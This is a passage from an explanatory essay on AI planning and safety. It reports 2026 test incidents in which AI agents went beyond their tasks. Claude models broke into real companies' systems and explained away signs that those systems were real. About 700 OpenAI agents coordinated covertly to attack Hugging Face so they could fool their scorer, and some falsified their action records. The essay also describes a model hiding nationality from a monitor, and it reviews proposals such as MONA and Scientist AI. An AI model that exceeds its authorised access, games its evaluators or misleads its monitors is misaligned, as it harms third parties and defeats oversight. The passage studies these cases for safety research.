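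The measure also compares separate attempts, so an agent can score as highly incoherent if it pursues a harmful plan single-mindedly in one attempt out of five and behaves well in the other four. Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the agent went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Counting each of those nine runs as an error of 1 and each of the others as 0 gives a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.17, for an incoherence of 79 per cent.

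By that figure the model was mostly a hot mess. But Christiano's example of an agent that invented a user to vouch for its code comes from this case, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes the agents' actions as "sustained". An agent can follow a plan coherently even if it does so in only a fifth of its runs. The plan served the task that the testers had set. But AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers did not yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real.

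### Four break-ins

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of four other cases. In each one, a Claude model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target as a test of its hacking ability. The instructions told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Each run used one agent and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How its reasoning described the surroundings | How the run ended |
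|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database | A simulation | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A replica of the whole internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
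| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's data | Machines belonging to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Mythos 5 clearly planned, at least in the loose sense. It had read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a package with a certain name, predicted that publishing a package under that name would get it into the target, and acted on that prediction. Much as a STRIPS planner does, it worked backwards from its goal, from the upload to the account it needed, and then to what it needed to open an account, which briefly included money. Losing its goal was not what went wrong in this run. The agent committed to the upload at about its 67th action and succeeded more than 1,300 actions later.

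The testers set the goal, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that an agent had a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Two of the agents would readily have given up. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it then broke into someone else's system. The research model lost its target when the test automatically shut down the target machine. Anthropic reran the case from that point with an added instruction letting the agent end an impossible task without penalty, and the agent did so every time within four turns. An agent whose goal was to get the hidden data for its own sake would have had no reason to stop.

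An agent that plans competently for an assigned task, over a day or so, can therefore do real harm without any long-range aim. Mythos 5 sought money and access because they were useful, but only for the exercise. This is instrumental convergence on a far smaller scale than the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. The run supports Soares's point about obstacles, since the agent treated a website's checks on new accounts as another obstacle to get around.

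### Keeping the goal and losing the limits

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases in the table as closer to operational failures, because the agents kept referring to a simulation. By September, the company thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote, and attributed the cases partly to biased reasoning, in which an agent interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

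Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly stated in its reasoning that the system was real for about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but explained it away during the task. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it described them as part of a realistic simulation.

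The researchers then returned to the point where the agent was about to commit to the upload, added signs that its surroundings were real, and reran it many times from there. The agent wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about the same as before. It chose its actions based on what it predicted would advance the task, and its predictions about harm to outsiders mostly didn't affect those choices. When it was told bluntly that the machine it was using was live on the public internet, it didn't upload the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

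The agent could pursue a subgoal for more than a thousand actions, but a reminder of its limits became much less effective within three turns. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when a message telling it to touch only the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns came in between.

Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack it. Authorisation came up in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent.

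The research model was the only one that stopped because it recognised a real company, and that was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the case from the moment of recognition, the agent stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have an even chance of doing so within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. The reruns show plenty of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues describe, but it affects whether the agent holds back, while its aim stays much the same.

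It is unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew it was attacking real systems. Tools that translate a network's activations into words sometimes described a real internet while the agent was writing about a simulation. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, because such tools can produce false descriptions. Either way, the agent's written reasoning was misleading. An automated monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the agent's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about half when researchers removed it. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so an agent can apparently mislead a monitor without planning to.

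### Getting around smaller barriers

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder behaviour, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and working around restrictions to reach data that required payment or special access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

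These actions need at most a very short plan. If training had rewarded an agent for obtaining data by any route that worked, it could also get around a restriction out of habit, like the office robot that learned to avoid its supervisor. The agent presumably obtained the data for its task, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests a further aim. Some of the behaviour occurred in internal use, not in tests, so the agent wrongly believing it was in a simulation probably can't explain all of it.

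CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The cause is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one developer's training.

### Seven hundred agents and one scorer

The most ambitious planning occurred at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a security test in July 2026 for which the company launched tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and many had accidentally received impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

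The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. One agent divided this problem into several lines of research and handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this one. The agents had created the arrangement of lead agent and workers that developers normally build into a harness.

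Working together also made the agents less vulnerable to any one agent's errors. When one of them reported a way into Hugging Face, another reproduced it before hundreds more joined in. Such checking is a form of the error correction that Hägele and colleagues thought would often be impractical for an agent acting in the world.

Mythos 5 explained away the evidence, but Wijk and colleagues found that these agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Their goal was also further from what the developers wanted. OpenAI had asked them to solve security problems, but they were pursuing a passing score, as Christiano's account of training would predict. Some also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others. An agent that cared only about its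 own score would not do that, so for a few days some of them were pursuing something beyond their assignment.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records investigators checked contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people, though people would have to rely on the same records to find out what had happened.

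Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight released models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding models for gaming a score can make larger schemes more likely, and it supports Hägele and colleagues' advice to study badly specified goals.

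### How the cases came to light

Anthropic found its first three cases by searching records of roughly 141,000 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic missed some records in that search, and the fourth case turned up in August. A wider scan of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The four cases came from only seven runs, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company's warning that the first three "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison".

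Seven runs are too few to establish how often such behaviour occurs. In 150 runs of a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those figures come from a situation designed to provoke harm, and the agents did harm only in runs where they correctly described their surroundings as at least partly fake.

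Developers wrote most of these accounts about their own products and chose what to disclose. AISI's report came from a government body, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four cases with wide access to records and staff. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment from it, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

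The cases are also weak evidence about hidden long-term goals. A patient agent with such a goal would avoid drawing attention to itself, so these agents' recklessness suggests they didn't have one. It suggests little about agents that behaved well in the same tests.

The incidents also can't show that agents fail more often by pursuing goals than by losing them, because nobody outside the laboratory hears about an agent that fails its test after forgetting its task in the second hour. Breaking into another company's database takes many hours of well-directed work, so the agents in those incidents had to keep track of their goals.

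## Would limiting planning make agents safer?

An agent that can keep track of a harmful subgoal for more than a thousand actions can do a lot of damage, so AI built without that ability might be safer. Several proposals try to keep most of the benefits of capable AI while removing something that makes agents dangerous, such as their freedom to act, their goals or their rewards for distant results. Few of these proposals remove planning, and Yann LeCun argues that AI would be safer if it planned more explicitly.

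### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that developers could build powerful AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A tool AI would likewise work out which action best served some purpose, then show a person the answer and the reasons for it.

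Such a tool still does most of the planning, since it has to predict the result of each option. Karnofsky's proposal removes the step in which the system carries out the best plan. This protects people only if they understand the recommendations well enough to reject the bad ones.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between committing to its upload and succeeding, and a person who spent a minute approving each one would have needed almost 22 hours. Gwern also argued that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. For example, nobody can learn the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games without trying things out.

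Companies now sell agents for long tasks, so Gwern seems to have been right about the market. But his argument is about usefulness, and a tool could still be safer. Developers who chose tools for safety would need customers or regulators to make up for what they lost.

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to avoid this trade-off in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, could do everything people want from a general agent. One might design a drug, another test the design for side effects, and a third plan the factory. Services could act and plan, and some could help build better services, but none would need a goal beyond its own task. Someone who wanted a long-range plan could ask several services for competing proposals and have others criticise them.

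A collection of services might still behave like one agent, as in Carlsmith's example of a company that automates its chief executive's work. Dividing work into separate tasks also requires agents to stay within those tasks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together had each been given a separate task. The case doesn't refute Drexler, because those agents were general-purpose models and he envisaged mostly specialised services. But it suggests that giving small tasks to very general agents provides little of the safety he hoped for.

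### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI that makes predictions but has no goals. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most loss-of-control risks. Their design, *Scientist AI*, keeps the intelligence, restricts the affordances and is meant to eliminate the goals.

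Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available observations and assigns each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions of the form "how likely is Y, given X?" Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient is to recover on a certain drug. The system might consider three theories of the illness, estimate the chance of recovery under each, and average the estimates, giving more weight to the more probable theories. It outputs a probability and keeps no memory of the question. It could predict what a liar would say in much the same way, without lying. The system predicts consequences but doesn't plan, because it doesn't use its predictions to choose what to do.

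Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build this system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it differently from a language model, on text relabeled to separate facts from claims. If a manufacturer's advertisement says a drug is safe, the training data would record that the manufacturer wrote this on a certain date, which is true whether or not the drug is safe. "The drug is safe" becomes a hidden variable whose probability the system has to estimate. The manufacturer's wish to sell the drug is another possible explanation for the advertisement. The system therefore learns to explain why people write things, and its training gives it less incentive to imitate them.

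They also require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that training never selects a predictor based on what happens after people use its predictions. Suppose the system predicts that a bank will fail, and customers who read the prediction withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the developers then rewarded the system for being right, they would be rewarding it for making its own forecast come true. Under consequence-invariant training, they could add the bank's failure to the data for a later training run but couldn't use it to choose between versions of the current predictor.

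Separate software decides whether to release each answer. The predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and how likely it is if nobody sees the answer. If these estimates are 2 per cent and 1 per cent, releasing the answer raises the log odds of harm by 0.70. The software withholds the answer if this increase exceeds a limit that people have set. The complete system therefore does plan in a very limited way, since it uses predicted consequences to choose between releasing and withholding an answer, but people can read the rule it uses to choose.

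### How strong is the safety case?

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training makes some more likely than others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both R and C should be small, but they don't measure them.

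The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many wrong safety judgements to fit together. If a harmful scheme needed 20 such errors, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance, all 20 would occur once in 10^40 cases. But a neural network's errors are often correlated. A network that wrongly treated one class of chemicals as harmless could make all 20 errors for that reason. The argument is therefore more convincing for elaborate deception than for harms caused by errors with a common source.

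The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, including harm. This improves on arguments that only count possible goals, because it makes explicit the assumption that training doesn't favour the dangerous cases. That assumption still needs testing, because a network might develop an internal planner if planning helped it make predictions. The paper does not fully rule out a hidden planner that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

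LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents its case as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The paper specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Its theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, data that omit an important hazard, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

Such an agent would be easy to build. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers. This is another form of the planning overhang. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and they want this guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

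A planner could still search for mistakes in the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail misses 1 per cent of harmful proposals, and an agent submits 100 versions of the same harmful plan. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one version gets through. The guardrail therefore also has to limit repeated attempts or treat them as a warning.

LawZero is likely to use the system as a guardrail first. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a tool that attaches to other companies' models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the system at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

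LawZero is also researching agents built on Scientist AI. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio thinks these might be more capable than today's agents because they would reason better. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to choose them, and Gwern's objection would be much weaker.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to train agents that can act but have less reason to learn harmful strategies. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. Some reward hacks take several steps, and people may not recognise the early steps as part of a hack.

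Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this connection. Training works like this:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer, who can be a person or another AI model, estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't get to see what the action actually leads to.
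3. Training adds this estimate to any immediate reward and adjusts the agent to make the sum larger.
4. The agent takes its next action, which training treats as a separate problem. Nothing that happens now changes the score for the earlier action.

At step *t*, the two methods therefore try to maximise different quantities:

$$\text{Ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+A_t$$

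Here r is the reward from the environment, γ is the discount factor, and A is the overseer's estimate. The overseer now has to supply the foresight, so the agent should learn long strategies only when the overseer can see why each step is useful.

One test, Camera Dropbox, shows the difference. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one of the two boxes, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in both. If the intended route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 20, the intended route earns 0.95 points and the hack earns 1.80, so ordinary training favours the hack.

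With MONA, the reward for the second box can't make an earlier move towards the camera look better. Both opening moves carry a penalty of 0.01. If the overseer gives 0.1 for moving a box towards the hole and −0.1 for moving it towards the camera, the total rewards are 0.09 and −0.11. The agent learns the intended move, although the overseer may never have considered that it could block the camera.

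### What happened in the tests

The other two experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer checked that each test case was correct but not that the set was thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write test cases so simple that a bad program could pass them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did poorly on better test cases that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

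In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality covertly through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model described the same finances as "leaving very little disposable income". The monitor found nothing wrong, but the model could tell from the tone which decision would earn the reward. The MONA model made decisions about as well as possible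 without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality hardly affected them.

The overseer's estimates don't have to be very accurate. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to them and could still train an agent to behave well without hacking. When the errors were large, they had to train the agent on rewards more than one step ahead, but the hacking returned if they extended this horizon too far.

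More importantly, the estimates should not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan test, the researchers scored each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. This rules out using real outcomes as the score, even though they are often the easiest thing to measure.

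In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined data that the original researchers had released for neural networks trained on the game. Agents with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with ones trained to recognise good behaviour from examples. Heath observed no hacking with the best of these, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

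That agent mostly failed to do anything useful, so the absence of hacking isn't very reassuring. It also trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The result shows little about how well a learned overseer could work. Learned overseers matter a great deal because nobody could pay people to judge every action of an agent that trains on millions of long tasks.

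### What MONA costs

MONA keeps agents from learning strategies whose benefits the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably have scored it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Such an agent can still become better than people, because it is often easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. But Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to reduce performance, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

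That advice looks weaker after the incidents of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. MONA never credits early steps with a later score, so agents trained with it would have had less practice at fooling scorers. Whether it would have prevented the attack is only a guess, because nobody has published a comparison on agents of that kind.

MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming test, the model could have written a program that recognised each test case and printed the expected answer. A model can also flatter a user in a single message. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which is hard when an agent can write and run a whole program as one action.

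Above all, MONA limits how far ahead training optimizes but doesn't remove an agent's ability to plan. A language model may already have learned to plan from human text, and could use that ability for a scheme that MONA never rewarded. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model, but MONA's immediate reward includes a judgement about the future, so predicting consequences remains useful. Like the business agent that pursues only its daily rating, the trained agent could still gain by misleading its current overseer.

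### Short jobs and distant results

If short-sighted training makes AI safer but less useful, it matters which work requires an AI to care about distant results. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argued that much AI safety research doesn't require this. An AI could write a paper under supervision, run a short experiment, look for bugs in a program or try to breach another system's security. People could reward it soon after it finished each task, and decide how the tasks fit into a longer project.

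Some researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think this won't be enough. On their view, preventing a catastrophe may require a task so long and difficult that only a superhuman AI working towards a distant result could do it. Carlsmith thinks this worry has some merit but doubts that the AI would need to be working towards a distant result. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. Her AI aims only for the reward she gives for its next suggestion. If she can recognise good suggestions, the AI's best strategy is to make them, and following them could make her rich. The AI would have helped with a long-term goal that she couldn't achieve alone, without having that goal itself.

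The example works only if she can tell good suggestions from bad ones. If she can't, Carlsmith notes, the safety plan will probably look good but fail. That is much better than a plan to take power, but it could still be disastrous if people relied on it. He also accepts that developers may not be able to give an AI only short-term goals, that someone could easily turn such an AI into a long-term optimiser, and that competitors may prefer to train directly for distant results.

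Recent evidence partly supports his distinction between producing and checking work. When models designed AI evaluations for METR, its staff could apparently tell that the evaluations were not useful, but spotting this did not give them useful ones. Checking will be harder for ideas whose value becomes clear only after years of further work.

People also sometimes want an AI to care about the distant future. Carlsmith points out that developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. An AI that cared only about today's reward would not itself object to such delayed harms, so its training or its supervisors would have to stop it from contributing to them.

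### Planning under fixed constraints

LeCun's proposal would instead make agents safer by building them around planning. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and a cost module to score those results. Part of the cost module is fixed, so learning can't change it. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first of them. LeCun has since called this approach "objective-driven AI" and argued that built-in guardrails would make it safer than a language model, whose good behaviour depends on training that a clever prompt may get around.

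Written as a constrained search, the idea is to choose actions a₁ to a_T that solve

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \text{task cost} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{predicted harm}_j \le \text{limit}_j \text{ for every guardrail } j$$

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pan of hot oil to the sink, and a guardrail forbids it from coming within a metre of a person. The shortest route takes 4 seconds but passes half a metre from a child, while another takes 9 seconds and stays two metres away. The robot rejects the short route however much time it would save. If the robot instead had only a penalty for coming close, it might take the short route when the time saved outweighed the penalty.

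A planner that checks every plan against the same constraint has an advantage over instructions in a prompt, because the constraint doesn't weaken over time. When Mythos 5 was reminded of its limits, the reminders lost much of their effect within three turns.

But the constraint applies only to what the world model predicts. If the model doesn't detect a child behind the door, the robot can satisfy the guardrail and still burn her. More search can make this worse. Caselli and colleagues found that a hierarchical planner chose macro-actions that its model wrongly predicted would succeed. A planner with guardrails could similarly find actions that its model wrongly predicts are safe, especially if those actions finish the task faster.

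The constraint can also be wrong. A rule about distance wouldn't stop the robot from leaving the pan where the child could pull it down later. People would have to add another rule for that, then others for knives, bleach and open windows. This may be manageable in a kitchen, but a complete set of rules is much harder to write for an agent that runs a business. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that it had permission to attack a real company. A guardrail against unauthorised access would not have helped if the guardrail had relied on the same belief.

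Explicit planning would also make an agent safer if people could read its plan before it acted. The plan would have to be readable and determine what the agent does, but current systems tend to have only one of these properties. In LeCun's design, the plan determines the action because the system carries out the first step its search selects. But the plan may consist of lists of numbers that people can't read, as in H-JEPA.

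Language models write plans that people can read, but what they write can be misleading, as it was with Mythos 5, and some of their reasoning may never be written down. Developers can test whether a written plan matters by changing a step and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes, much as researchers altered the plans inside the Sokoban agent. They can also make the plan binding by using a harness that carries out only steps a person has approved, but the agent may have to stop for approval whenever something unexpected happens.

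### Rules aimed at planning

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues proposed banning sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. To enforce the ban, regulators would need to identify these agents before anyone had built them. The proposal therefore treats a system as dangerously capable if the resources used to train it might be enough to give it dangerous abilities.

Training computation is easy to count. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But *Position*, a 2025 paper by Osogami of IBM Research, argues that training computation is a poor measure for agents that get much of their ability from reasoning and searching after training. That later computation is hard to count, because several people may run the same agent in parallel, and an agent can store the results of a long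 search and reuse them with very little further computation.

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent can take in a row before it must consult a person. If experience showed that sequences of up to 1,000 actions were very safe, regulators could allow 1,001, and raise the limit further as evidence accumulated. When several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions.

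A limit of 50 actions would have interrupted Mythos 5, which committed to its harmful upload at about its 67th action, and given someone a chance to ask what it was doing. That person might not have noticed the problem, since the agent described the exercise as a simulation. The paper also leaves open what counts as one action. If running a program counts as one, an agent could put a thousand operations into a single program. Nor does the paper specify how to detect agents whose work combines by chance.

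Existing rules mostly treat planning as a warning sign. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing systemic risks. It separately lists the tendency to seek power. Neither entry bans a model, and under the code developers should judge such features together with the model's other abilities and how people will use it.

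The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, addresses instrumental reasoning that could let a model undermine human control. At the lower of its two levels, a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough to be a threat if developers add no further protection. The framework suggests that automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning might be enough at this level. At the higher level, monitoring can no longer rule out the danger, and the framework leaves the necessary protections to further research. This approach targets the dangerous use of planning more precisely than a limit on planning would, but monitoring works only if the model has to write down the relevant reasoning.

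### Could a regulator measure planning?

To limit planning, a regulator would have to decide where to look for it, because planning can happen in different parts of each design.

| Design | What it removes or restricts | Where planning can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Acting without a person's decision | In the tool and its user |
| AI services | Open-ended tasks | In each service, and in whoever combines them |
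| Scientist AI | Goals and most ways of acting | In the software or people that use its predictions |
| MONA | Credit for later rewards | In the overseer and possibly the agent |
| LeCun's planner | Plans predicted to break a guardrail | In the system itself |

Neither an agent's behaviour nor the length of the tasks it completes shows how much it plans. Researchers have so far found only short plans in networks' activations, so failing to find a plan in a leading model would be weak evidence that it had none.

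Regulators could check some related things much more easily. They could read a developer's training code to see how many steps back it credits a reward, or examine logs to see how long an agent ran before a person reviewed its work. They could also test whether an agent does better with more time to think before acting, the property Garfinkel associated with planning. But extra time can help a model in other ways, so this test wouldn't isolate planning either.

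Even a perfect test for planning could miss a dangerous agent. *Position* describes agents that search for a good sequence of steps and then retrain themselves to carry it out without searching. Suppose an agent worked out over several days how to get past a company's security checks, and its developers then trained a smaller model to copy the successful actions. A test would correctly show that the smaller model didn't plan, but the model could still get past the checks.
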